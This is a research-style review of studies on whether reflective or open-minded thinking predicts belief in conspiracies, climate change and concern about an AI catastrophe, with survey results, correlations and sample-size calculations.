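| Global warming is partly human-caused and a serious problem | 0.28 | 0.06 |

With samples of this size, chance could easily produce correlations of up to about 0.12 in the AOT-E column and 0.08 in the CRT column.

The rows on vaccines, modified foods and technology are the most relevant to AI, because they contain alarming claims about things people have made. High scorers on both measures were less likely to accept these claims. The claim about technology is the closest to AI, but someone could reject it and still fear AI, because they could think that technology has done far more good than harm and expect AI to be an exception.

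Nuclear power is an exception to this pattern. People with high CRT scores were slightly more likely to call it safe, but people with high AOT-E scores were not. Among Democrats in the third sample, high AOT-E scorers were less likely to call it safe (-0.20). Open-minded people therefore show no general tendency to dismiss technological dangers.

A habit of agreeing with statements probably doesn't explain these results. It could have contributed in the first sample, where agreeing lowered the score on five of the eight AOT-E items and raised the score on every conspiracy item. But the "opinions" version has four items worded each way, and its correlation with conspiracy beliefs was still -0.25. After Pennycook and colleagues controlled for CRT scores, the AOT-E still predicted all the main groups of beliefs, so its correlations with them weren't due only to cognitive reflection.

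### Differences between Democrats and Republicans

The third sample, of 778 people, was large enough to compare political groups. AOT-E scores predicted most beliefs better among Democrats.

| Claim | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General conspiracy theories | -0.32 | -0.06 | -0.12 |
| Paranormal claims | -0.33 | -0.15 | -0.14 |
| Technology causes more problems than it helps solve | -0.39 | -0.23 | -0.24 |
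| Global warming is partly human-caused and a serious problem | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The gaps between Democrats and Republicans on conspiracies and global warming are wider than chance alone would usually produce. Careless answers from Republicans don't explain them either, since the main scales were about as reliable in both parties and equal shares admitted to answering at random. Pennycook and colleagues considered whether Republicans hear "evidence" as a liberal word and resist the questions. They thought this unlikely, because the CRT was also a weaker predictor among Republicans, and few people would object to its word problems on political grounds. They also suggested, but did not test, that conservatives' beliefs depend more on which groups and sources they follow.

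A study of AI risk on a liberal-leaning online platform could therefore find a stronger correlation, whether positive or negative, than it would in the country as a whole.

### Climate change and able reasoners

Climate change is a difficult test of the view that reflection makes people doubt alarming claims, because scientists broadly agree that the alarm is justified. Researchers have also long disagreed about whether better reasoners use their ability to find the truth about climate change or to defend their side.

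The dispute began with a 2012 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues. Pennycook and colleagues report that in this study, science literacy and numeracy correlated with concern about climate risks at 0.08 among liberals and -0.12 among conservatives. Kahan argued that people use their reasoning skills to defend their group's beliefs and so protect their standing in the group. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, a study of need for cognition and risk judgement, reports that Kahan later found similar polarisation with the CRT and numeracy tests, and over nuclear power as well as climate change. Kahan and a co-author extended the argument to actively open-minded thinking in 2016, and Baron disputed their interpretation of the data a year later.

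Pennycook and colleagues argue that Kahan's theory requires reflection both to push liberals towards a liberal belief and to push conservatives away from it. They found no scientific issue on which either the AOT-E or the CRT had significant effects in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans. Of ten political issues, only capital punishment showed this pattern, and only for the AOT-E.

This evidence against Kahan is weaker than it sounds. In their third sample, CRT scores correlated with belief in global warming at 0.19 among Democrats and -0.12 among Republicans. The Republican correlation is as large as the one Kahan reported for conservatives. It was not statistically significant, but the sample included only 223 Republicans, too few to reliably detect an effect that small. The AOT-E results are stronger evidence against Kahan, because the correlation among Republicans was slightly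 positive.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tried to settle the matter with experiments. They pointed out that party affiliation is not the same as belief about climate change, since many Republicans accept that people contribute to global warming. In their pilot study, people with higher CRT scores judged arguments about climate change in a more partisan way, as Kahan would predict. The effect disappeared once they controlled for what each person already believed about the climate.

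Bago and colleagues then gave Americans six real arguments, three for and three against human-caused warming. Some participants could take as long as they liked, while others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while reading. Those without these constraints judged the arguments more in line with their existing beliefs about the climate. Thinking did not increase the influence of party affiliation once the researchers accounted for those beliefs.

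Judging an argument by what one already believes can be rational. If a stranger's claim conflicts with much of what you know, the stranger may well be unreliable. But when people judge arguments this way, reflection need not move them in any particular direction. Someone who already thinks technology is out of control might use their extra thought to find support for the argument that AI is dangerous, while someone who thinks computers are just elaborate calculators might use it to find flaws. These opposite effects could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero between reflection and concern.

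More recent evidence somewhat contradicts Kahan. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, cite several failed replications of the polarisation effect and describe a growing consensus that analytic thinking usually improves people's judgement of scientific claims, or at least does not increase bias.

Yilmaz and Ståhl gave 470 Mechanical Turk workers the CRT and CRT-2, and asked how much they valued basing their beliefs on logic and evidence. Among conservatives who put little value on this, more reflective people accepted less science, while among conservatives who valued it highly, more reflective people accepted more. In a second study of 512 people, reflection was not more closely tied to science beliefs among those who valued logic and evidence, but it was when Yilmaz and Ståhl pooled the two studies. They had also abandoned their planned grouping of the science questions because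 it didn't fit the data, so the result needs another replication.

In a simpler result from the first study that bears directly on AI, scores on the combined reflection test correlated at 0.30 with scepticism about alternative medicine but at only 0.14 with science beliefs. In Pennycook's second sample, the CRT similarly predicted doubt about conspiracies and the paranormal better than it predicted acceptance of global warming. People may be able to reject a bad claim just by noticing that a tempting answer is wrong, but to accept a surprising true claim they also need knowledge, or trust in someone who has it.

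### Trusting the experts

That trust may explain why actively open-minded thinking predicts concern about climate change better than the CRT does. Árvai, Cohen and colleagues (2024) write in *I think, therefore I act, Revisited* that people who think this way judge the size of risks more accurately. They also write that when these people lack knowledge of a subject, they are open to "outsourcing" the critical thinking to credible experts and are better at telling who deserves trust. Árvai and colleagues report that a follow-up study on COVID-19 confirmed this account. The account also fits Pennycook's second sample, in which trust in scientists correlated at 0.27 with the "opinions" version of the AOT-E and at 0.15 with the CRT.

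Other studies of COVID-19 have had conflicting results. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* reviews several. In one, people with higher CRT scores took fewer precautions against the disease, but in another, people who relied on intuition behaved less responsibly. A third found no effect of CRT scores on precautions, although high scorers believed fewer conspiracy theories.

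In a study by Erceg and colleagues, people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test or on actively open-minded thinking knew more about COVID-19 and held fewer unfounded beliefs about it. Only actively open-minded thinking correlated with responsible behaviour, such as washing hands and avoiding physical contact. However, another team found that actively open-minded thinking did not predict precautions.

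So even when health authorities issued a clear warning, high scorers were better at avoiding false beliefs but not consistently more cautious. AI is a harder case because the experts disagree. Someone who defers to Yampolskiy will be nearly certain of catastrophe, and someone who defers to LeCun will dismiss the risk. We therefore can't use a person's willingness to rely on experts to predict how worried they will be unless we also know which experts they find credible.

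### When scepticism helps and when it harms

Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, point out that doubting official accounts protects people from propaganda but also leads them to reject sound science. Trusting those accounts does the reverse, so whether either attitude helps depends on whether the official account deserves belief. The paper argues that actively open-minded thinking avoids this trade-off.

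Their evidence comes from 682 American adults. *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) describes how these adults were recruited on the online platform Prolific. Participants judged conspiracy theories that investigators had examined for many years. Some were false, such as the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and others were true. The table shows how four attitudes correlated with belief in each kind.

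| Attitude | r with belief in false conspiracies | r with belief in true conspiracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in hidden forces behind events | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Anti-establishment attitudes | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Credulity towards government | -0.12 | -0.35 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | -0.38 | 0.04 |

Suspicious people believed more of both the true and the false theories, and people who trusted the government believed fewer of both. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking rejected the false theories without rejecting the true ones, and scores on this trait correlated at 0.36 with the ability to tell the two apart.

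However, 0.04 is indistinguishable from zero. High scorers did better almost entirely because they rejected false theories. They were no more likely than others to accept strange but true stories. If AI catastrophe is a real danger that sounds like a conspiracy theory or a film plot, this result gives no reason to expect open-minded people to recognise it sooner than others.

Stanovich and Toplak also wrote or borrowed nine contested statements that would appeal to liberals. One was that the Trump campaign had staged the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and 29% of participants agreed with it to some extent. Liberals were more likely to believe it (0.34), but people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking were less likely to (-0.15), even though they tended to be liberal. Their scores correlated negatively with belief in seven of the nine statements, five of them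 significantly, and had no significant positive correlation with belief in any. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that such people can set aside their beliefs while considering a claim, and so avoid defaulting to the party line.

All nine statements were meant to appeal to liberals, so the study can't show how well open-minded people resist claims meant to appeal to conservatives. The results also depend on the researchers' judgement of which claims lack support. For one statement, that most living white Americans descend from slave owners, they relied partly on queries to AI chatbots. Nobody can sort claims about AI catastrophe into true and false in this way. It is also unclear which account of AI risk is the official one, so a person who distrusts authority might doubt either scientists who warn of extinction or companies that call their products safe.

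### Belief in the end of the world

Some people expect the world to end soon for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about such beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third of these Americans thought the world would end in their lifetime.

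The questionnaire covers five aspects of belief about the end: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much control a person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Billet told DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people took "the end" to mean human extinction, while others took it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a transformation that might lead to utopia.

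Each participant in the main survey answered questions about one randomly chosen group of risks: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe the risks were and how much harm they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that this included spending 10% of US GDP on the problem and overthrowing the government.

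People who thought the end of the world was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause it also saw greater risks, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were.

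AI appeared only in the technological group, together with disinformation. Because participants were randomly assigned to one of five groups, about 280 would have answered about that one. They rated its severity, not the probability of an AI catastrophe, and someone could give a high rating because of disinformation.

The study doesn't show how cognitive style relates to apocalyptic views. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) lists neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism among the traits the researchers took into account. Neither that article nor the universities' announcements mention the CRT, need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking.

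Religion might link open-minded thinking to concern about AI. People who score high on the AOT-E are less religious, and nonreligious people in Billet's survey felt that the end of the world was further off, which should make them less worried about risks such as AI. But they were also less likely to expect God to cause it, which should make them more willing to support drastic prevention. These effects would probably be small. For example, if open-mindedness correlated at -0.20 with the belief that the end is near, and that belief correlated at 0.30 with how severe AI risk seems, this path would contribute a correlation of only -0.06 (-0.20 × 0.30).

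### Doomsday lore or expert warning

Applying these findings to AI is an inference, because none of the studies measured both cognitive style and concern about an AI catastrophe. The findings suggest that reflective people mostly doubt alarming claims that experts reject. Whether reflective people worry less about AI should therefore depend on whether they see AI catastrophe as doomsday lore or as an expert warning.

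Warnings about AI risk resemble prophecies in that they predict the end of humanity, which has no precedent. They also resemble warnings about climate change, since they involve no supernatural power or secret plot and prominent scientists take them seriously. People who know AI risk mainly from films will probably think of it differently from those who have seen researchers sign a statement about extinction.

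A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that among people who regard AI catastrophe as doomsday lore, concern correlates with thinking style as belief in conspiracy theories did in Pennycook's second sample, and that among those who regard it as an expert warning, concern correlates as belief in global warming did. If the two groups have similar thinking-style scores and levels of concern, the overall correlation is the average of the two groups' correlations, weighted by group size.

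| Share who see an expert warning | Expected r, AOT-E and AI concern | Expected r, CRT and AI concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | -0.25 | -0.13 |
| 20% | -0.14 | -0.09 |
| 50% | 0.02 | -0.04 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.06 |

If the public is evenly divided, the AOT-E will appear unrelated to concern about AI overall, although the two are related within each group. The correlation could also change sign within a few years as more people hear about AI from scientists, even if no one's thinking style changes.

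The CRT correlation stays close to zero or negative whatever the division. A correlation of 0.15 or more would therefore be hard to explain by trust in experts alone, and would be a reason to check whether reflective people had followed the argument itself. A mostly Democratic sample would be an exception, because CRT scores correlated at 0.19 with belief in global warming among Democrats.

The calculation leaves out that thinking style may affect which group a person belongs to. If open-minded people are more likely to find out who is issuing the warnings, more of them will see AI catastrophe as an expert concern, and the correlation will be more positive than in the table, but it will be more negative if reflective people are more aware of how many prophecies have failed.

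Researchers could add a few survey questions to find out how people classify AI catastrophe. If concern about AI rises with belief in conspiracy theories and in an imminent end of the world, many respondents probably see AI catastrophe as doomsday lore. If concern rises instead with trust in scientists and concern about the climate, they more likely see it as an expert warning.

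## Surveys of the public

No published survey appears to report how the CRT, need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking relates to the public's concern about an AI catastrophe. This holds for worry, probability and priority, and for questions about both extinction and losing control of AI. Several surveys measure one of these traits alongside some attitude to AI. The closest, from Germany, includes a statement about existential threats. Its data are public, so anyone with basic statistics software could calculate the missing correlation.

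### A German survey with both measures

In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) examined whether people would join organised policy discussions if AI did tasks such as summarising contributions. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 adults from an online panel, using quotas to match the German population on age, gender, region and education.

Participants rated four need-for-cognition statements from 1 to 7, and the resulting scale had a reliability of 0.90. They also rated five statements about the risks of AI, which formed an index with a reliability of 0.83.

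| Statement about AI | Average agreement (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- |
| Unchecked development could pose existential threats to humanity | 4.91 |
| We risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions | 4.78 |
| Political parties will manipulate voters more successfully | 4.61 |
| Military AI can escalate conflicts unintentionally | 4.47 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment | 4.16 |

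People agreed most with the statement about existential threats, but it is easy to accept because it concerns only what "unchecked" AI "could" do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could agree as completely as someone who puts it at 90%. Agreement is therefore a loose measure of how likely people think extinction is, and an even looser one of how much they worry about it or what priority they give it.

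Jungherr and Rauchfleisch used need for cognition and the risk index to predict willingness to join a discussion, but did not report how the two correlate. People with a higher need for cognition were more willing to take part, and people who saw more risk in AI were put off more by AI moderators. Neither result shows whether people who enjoy thinking see more risk in AI, because the regression estimates each predictor's contribution with the other held constant.

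With 1,850 people, the missing correlation would have a margin of error of only about ±0.05. It would be worth calculating separately for the existential-threat statement, since the full index also covers jobs and elections. A single statement is less reliable, but this would lower the observed correlation only slightly. If the true correlation were 0.20, the observed correlation would average about 0.17 for the index and about 0.15 for a single statement with a reliability of 0.6.

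A bigger worry is that agreeing raises the score on all four need-for-cognition statements and all five risk statements, so a habit of agreeing could create a positive correlation between the two scores. The questionnaire's five statements about the benefits of AI, worded in the same direction, allow a partial check. If need for cognition correlated about equally with benefits and with risks, a habit of agreeing would be a likely explanation, though the result could also mean that people who enjoy thinking expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

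Careless answers could have a similar effect, because anyone who ticks the same column all the way down a grid makes unrelated scales look related. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch hid an attention check in a grid of statements, and 342 people failed it, roughly one in six of those who took the pilot or the main survey. But the researchers excluded only people who failed at least two of three checks, so most of the 342 stayed in. Repeating the calculation without them would be worthwhile.

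### Acceptance, sentiment and checking AI's answers

The other surveys that include a cognitive-style measure examine attitudes less closely related to catastrophe. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 Arab participants. It described situations that differed in whether people could choose an alternative to AI and whether AI was already popular, then measured acceptance (perceived personal and social benefits) and fear (ethical concerns and risks).

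Rahman and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition were more accepting of AI, as were people who felt in control of their own lives. More neurotic people were more fearful. Overall, personality predicted attitudes less well than the researchers had expected. Their fear measure covers ethical concerns and risks in general, so even a clear link between it and need for cognition would be weak evidence about how need for cognition relates to concern about extinction.

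*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on AI advice with 455 participants, included three need-for-cognition statements and four statements about AI in general, such as "I believe that AI will improve my life". Both scales were reliable (0.88 and 0.93), but the researchers treated them as exploratory and left them out of their main analyses. A correlation between the two scales would show how need for cognition relates to optimism about AI rather than to concern about catastrophe.

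*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, the study that used all three measures, has an outcome even less related to catastrophe. Its 13-item scale measures whether people verify what a chatbot tells them, want to understand how such systems work, and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. A person can check every answer a chatbot gives without having any view on whether AI will end humanity. High scorers were better at telling true from false answers in a fact-checking task with a chatbot, and they used AI more often.

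Searches for more studies can be confusing because psychologists use the abbreviation NFC for both need for cognition and need for closure. Need for closure is a desire for order and predictability that goes with discomfort about ambiguity and with closed-mindedness. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of attitudes to ChatGPT, uses NFC in this second sense and cites earlier research in which people with a high need for closure had more negative attitudes to AI. People who score high on actively open-minded thinking might therefore like AI more, but that is an inference from a different scale and a different outcome.

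### Why accepting AI is not the reverse of fearing catastrophe

The results on acceptance are weak evidence for the prediction that reflective people worry less about AI. Acceptance is mostly about whether AI is useful or pleasant to have around, while worry about an AI catastrophe is about what more powerful systems might do later. Someone who uses a chatbot all day can still think there is a 10% chance that its successors will kill everyone, and someone who thinks AI is useless may therefore not fear it.

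Several surveys have measured the correlation between favourable and fearful views of AI. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. One of the seven statements in their fear scale was about AI becoming "uncontrollable", so the scale is one of the closest to a measure of worry about catastrophe in the surveys here. Fear of the singularity correlated at only -0.30 with favourable attitudes to AI. Both scales had reliabilities of about 0.95, so measurement error hardly weakened the correlation.

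Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found something similar for technology in general. Its perceived benefits and risks in daily life correlated at -0.33 in a model that removes measurement error. *Dual mediating effects of anxiety to use and acceptance attitude* found a correlation of -0.36 between anxiety about AI and acceptance of it among 180 nursing students.

*Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI*, a survey of 377 students, found a stronger negative relationship between acceptance and fear of AI, with a Kendall's tau of -0.45. Kendall's tau compares rankings and is usually closer to zero than r. If both attitudes follow a bell curve, this tau corresponds to an r of about -0.65, which means acceptance accounts for less than half of the variation in fear.

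A trait can also predict one attitude much better than the other. Among the medical students, knowledge of AI correlated at 0.29 with acceptance but at only -0.12 with fear. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), which surveyed Americans through an interactive website, likewise reports that people who knew little about AI were less hopeful than those who knew more but had similar fears. Only about 20 people named each fear, so the groups in that comparison were small. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* argues on similar grounds that positive and negative views are not two ends of one scale.

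Some researchers don't separate hopes about AI from fears about it. *Attitudes towards AI* introduced a scale that runs from aversion to enthusiasm, with statements worded in both directions. This is a sensible way to measure general liking, but someone who expects AI to cure cancer and thinks it might later destroy humanity would get a middling score, as would someone with no opinion.

Simple arithmetic shows how little a result about acceptance can reveal. If need for cognition correlates at a with acceptance, and acceptance correlates at b with fear, the correlation between need for cognition and fear must lie within these limits:

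ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Rahman and colleagues' result might correspond to a correlation of about 0.15 between need for cognition and acceptance, and Coelho and colleagues' result gives a correlation of -0.30 between acceptance and fear. The correlation between need for cognition and fear could then be anything from about -0.99 to 0.90. With the medical students' stronger correlation of -0.65 between acceptance and fear, the range would still be -0.85 to 0.65. If need for cognition were related to fear only through acceptance, their correlation would be -0.045 (0.15 × -0.30), and a researcher would need almost 3,900 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

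People who enjoy thinking may also accept AI because they like science. *Conditional Values* (2026), a cross-country comparison, found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology best predicted favourable views of AI. The link was weaker in some settings, and the study notes that AI also raises concerns about autonomous action and opacity. A person who trusts science may expect AI to improve medicine and also believe the scientists who warn that it could end humanity.

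### What predicts worry about AI

Some surveys have come closer to measuring concern about AI catastrophe but did not include a measure of cognitive style. They are a useful benchmark because they show how strongly other traits predict this concern.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, after randomly assigning some of them to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. "P(doom)" usually means the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they mostly measured worry. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", quoted by Hedrih (2026) in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*.

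People were more positive about AI's large-scale impact if they were agreeable, socially confident or comfortable with technology, and less positive if they were neurotic or lonely. Rahman and colleagues also found that neurotic people were more fearful, so temperament probably matters for worry. This could confound studies of cognitive style, because if people who enjoy hard thinking also tend to be calmer, need for cognition would correlate negatively with worry even if thinking had no effect on it.

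The more detailed benchmark comes from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools on reasoning. In October 2025, it asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 issues, from low-quality AI content to AI-enabled authoritarian control (Travis M., *Study Report*). Extinction was not on the list. The closest issues were superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, and ceding more and more control to AIs. People can be concerned about superintelligence for reasons other than extinction, such as losing their jobs to it.

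People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variance in all 16 concerns. The five risk statements in the German survey have a reliability of 0.83, which implies a similar average correlation of about 0.49. People who fear existential threats from AI therefore also tend to fear unemployment and manipulated elections.

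This general factor makes it hard to study concern about catastrophe with one question. Suppose a thinking style correlates at -0.15 with general concern about AI and has no separate connection to worry about superintelligence. If general concern accounts for half the variance in that worry, the style will still correlate with it at about -0.11 (-0.15 × √0.5). A researcher might conclude that reflective people dismiss the argument about superintelligence, when they are only a little less worried about AI in general. Asking about deepfakes and jobs in the same survey would help the researcher tell the difference.

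Clearer Thinking also tested how well 12 background traits, including age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI, predicted a person's average concern. Together they explained 8% of the variance. By comparison, beliefs about the end of the world explained about 15% of the variance in Billet and colleagues' ratings of global risks. The 8% overstates how well the traits predict concern, because in a sample of 403 people, 12 traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3% by chance. The usual correction lowers the figure to about 5%.

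A correlation of 0.20 between cognitive style and concern would therefore be notable, although it sounds small. It would explain 4% of the variance, nearly as much as the 12 background traits combined.

### How many people a survey needs

A survey can easily miss a correlation of this size. Researchers usually call a correlation significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. They also want high power, the probability of getting a significant result when the correlation is real, and 80% is the usual target. The number of people they need is approximately:

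n = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% standard, and 0.84, from the 80% target. For small correlations, z is almost the same as r. With an r of 0.10, z is 0.1003, and the formula gives about 780 people. Halving the correlation to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number to about 3,100.

The next table applies the formula to the sample sizes of the surveys above. The last two surveys measured need for cognition, but the first two had no measure of cognitive style, so their rows show what a study of that size could do.

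| Survey | People | Smallest r with 80% power | Power if the true r is 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coelho and colleagues | 159 | 0.22 | 24% |
| Travis M. | 403 | 0.14 | 52% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 639 | 0.11 | 72% |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | 1,850 | 0.07 | 99% |

A survey of about 400 people, a common size in this field, has a roughly even chance of missing a correlation of 0.10. Rahman and colleagues' full sample is large enough to reliably detect correlations slightly above 0.10, but an analysis of the UK or Arab group alone could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.16 or larger.

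Small surveys also overestimate the correlations they detect. With 400 people, an observed correlation has to reach about 0.10 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, the significant correlations average about 0.14, because the lower ones are excluded. With 159 people, they would average about 0.20. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the first few published correlations between cognitive style and concern will probably be too large.

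These calculations assume an observed correlation of 0.10. If instead the true correlation is 0.10 and a single question measures concern with a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.07 for the 18-item need-for-cognition scale, and a study would need about 1,500 people. For the three-item CRT, the correlation would be about 0.06, and a study would need about 2,100.

Correlations with yes-or-no outcomes are even harder to detect, particularly when few people say yes. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. An estimated 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. The question has the advantage that people cannot agree with it out of habit, but splitting them into 9% and 91% discards most of the information about how likely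 each person thinks extinction is. If a thinking style correlated at 0.10 with an underlying tendency to see AI as a threat, its correlation with naming AI would be about 0.06, and detecting that would take about 2,400 people.

Researchers need even larger samples to test whether the correlation is stronger among people who have encountered the argument for AI risk. To detect a difference of 0.10 between the correlations in two groups, they need about 1,570 people in each. A random sample of the public would have to be far larger than 3,140 to include enough people who have encountered the argument.

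### Education, gender, politics and knowledge

A large sample does not help if something else produces the correlation. Four background variables need particular attention in public surveys.

People with more education tend to score higher on tests such as the CRT, but the relation between education and AI attitudes is unclear. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of 1,330 Americans, notes that earlier surveys found no consistent pattern for education or income. In Coelho and colleagues' sample, education correlated at only -0.04 with fear of the singularity. On these figures, education would create very little false correlation between test scores and concern about AI.

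Gender is a more likely confounder. Women were somewhat more concerned than men in Clearer Thinking's survey, and more afraid of the singularity in Coelho and colleagues' sample, while men tend to score higher on the original CRT. Suppose being male correlates at 0.30 with CRT scores and at -0.12 with concern (a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation between men and women). Gender alone would then produce a correlation of about -0.04 between the CRT and concern. This is small, but it matters when researchers are looking for correlations of 0.10.

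**Politics** was unrelated to overall concern in Clearer Thinking's data. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about AI causing inequality and discrimination, with correlations of -0.22 and -0.16, but no more or less concerned about the other 14 issues. These results may have changed since October 2025 as governments have started to regulate AI. Even without an overall party gap, cognitive style could predict concern differently within each party, as it does with global warming. Controlling for party in a regression would average over that difference, so researchers should also report the correlation separately for each party.

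**Knowledge of AI** is the hardest to interpret. Clearer Thinking found almost no relation between how much people said they knew and how concerned they were (-0.06), and no sign of a nonlinear one, although only 10 of the 403 respondents called themselves experts. Someone who knows a lot about using AI at work may never have heard the argument for catastrophe, so researchers who want to control for exposure should ask people whether they have encountered that argument.

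Controlling for knowledge can also give the wrong answer, depending on which variables cause which. In the next table, every causal link has a strength of 0.30.

| What is really happening | r between need for cognition and worry | The same r after controlling for knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need for cognition leads people to learn about AI, which makes them worry | 0.09 | 0 |
| Learning about AI makes people both enjoy thinking and worry | 0.09 | 0 |
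| Need for cognition and worry each lead people to learn about AI, but neither affects the other | 0 | -0.10 |

In the first row, cognitive style affects worry, and controlling for knowledge hides that effect. In the second, the control correctly removes a spurious correlation. A survey taken at a single point in time would produce the same numbers in both cases.

The third row is less intuitive. Among people who know a lot about AI, those who don't enjoy thinking must usually have had another reason to learn about it, and worry is a common one. Knowledgeable people with a low need for cognition will therefore be unusually worried, which creates a negative correlation between need for cognition and worry that doesn't exist in the population. The same thing can happen without any statistical control if a survey is advertised as being about AI, because people who like thinking and people who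 worry about AI will both be more likely to sign up.

Controlling for other attitudes to AI is riskier still. In Coelho and colleagues' simple correlations, people who feared the singularity had less favourable attitudes to AI (-0.30). Their full model also included general feelings about the singularity, such as optimism, and in that model fear had a positive total effect on favourable attitudes (0.32). Fear is unlikely to make people like AI. Fear and general feelings about the singularity are so strongly correlated (-0.58) that holding one constant changes what the other measures. A study that controlled for general attitudes to AI while testing whether cognitive style predicts fear of catastrophe could have the same problem.

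Controls that overlap with one another cause a milder version of this. Clearer Thinking's regression included three measures of political views, and each could have looked unimportant because the other two contained the same information. The simple correlations between these measures and each of the 16 concerns were a useful check, and they confirmed that politics mattered little. Researchers who study cognitive style could likewise report the simple correlation first, then one adjusted for age and gender, which neither thinking style nor worry can change, and finally one adjusted for knowledge. If adjusting for knowledge changes the correlation, a survey alone cannot explain why. An experiment that randomly assigns people to read about AI risk would at least remove the uncertainty about who has seen the argument.

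## Effective altruists and rationalists

Most effective altruists and rationalists have already heard the argument for AI risk, so studying them should show more clearly than public surveys whether people who enjoy thinking, or who check their first reactions, find it more convincing. But members chose to join these communities and hear about AI from one another, which could also affect how concerned they are.

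It matters whether a study compares members of these communities with outsiders or with one another. Effective altruists score higher than other people on need for cognition, and one study found that they also do better on the CRT. But no published study appears to have tested whether any of the three measures predicts worry about an AI catastrophe, or the probability people give it, within either community. The closest study measured the priority given to AI risk and other long-term causes combined, and it reported no link with need for cognition that survived controls for age and sex.

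### How effective altruists score

The largest study is the 2018 EA Survey of effective altruists. In an optional section, 1,511 people responded to four statements from the standard need-for-cognition questionnaire. They averaged 4.35 on a five-point scale (standard deviation 0.61), and the most common response to each statement was the highest-scoring one.

The UCLA students in Thomson and Oppenheimer's study averaged only about 3.3 per statement, but they rated all 18 statements, and some of the 14 left out of the survey may be harder to agree with. The survey's analysts made a better comparison with American and British samples that rated the same four statements, and effective altruists still scored higher. Most of the effective altruists were men, who tend to score higher on this scale, but the analysts doubted that this explained the whole gap. Some of it may also arise because people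 who volunteer for extra personality questions enjoy thinking more than those who skip them.

*Who gives?* (Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom, 2023) studied people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, which is closely associated with effective altruism. The pledgers scored higher than a comparison group on both need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking. The study included 294 pledgers and 240 others from six countries (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*). The researchers matched the groups on country but did not measure income, so the pledgers could have scored higher partly because they were richer or better educated.

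*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies to include the CRT. It compared 119 effective altruists with 176 members of the public and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. Effective altruists scored higher than the public on need for cognition, the CRT and a set of other problems in which a common mental shortcut gives the wrong answer. They did not score significantly higher on actively open-minded thinking.

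| Study | Need for cognition | CRT | Actively open-minded thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 EA Survey | Higher | Not measured | Not measured |
| Wilks and colleagues | Higher | Not reported | Higher |
| Law and colleagues | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The two results on actively open-minded thinking may not conflict. Given their group sizes, Wilks and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.24 standard deviations. Law and colleagues needed a gap of about 0.33 for the same chance, or 0.38 after a standard correction for comparing three groups. If the true gap is 0.25, a study the size of Law and colleagues' would miss it about half the time.

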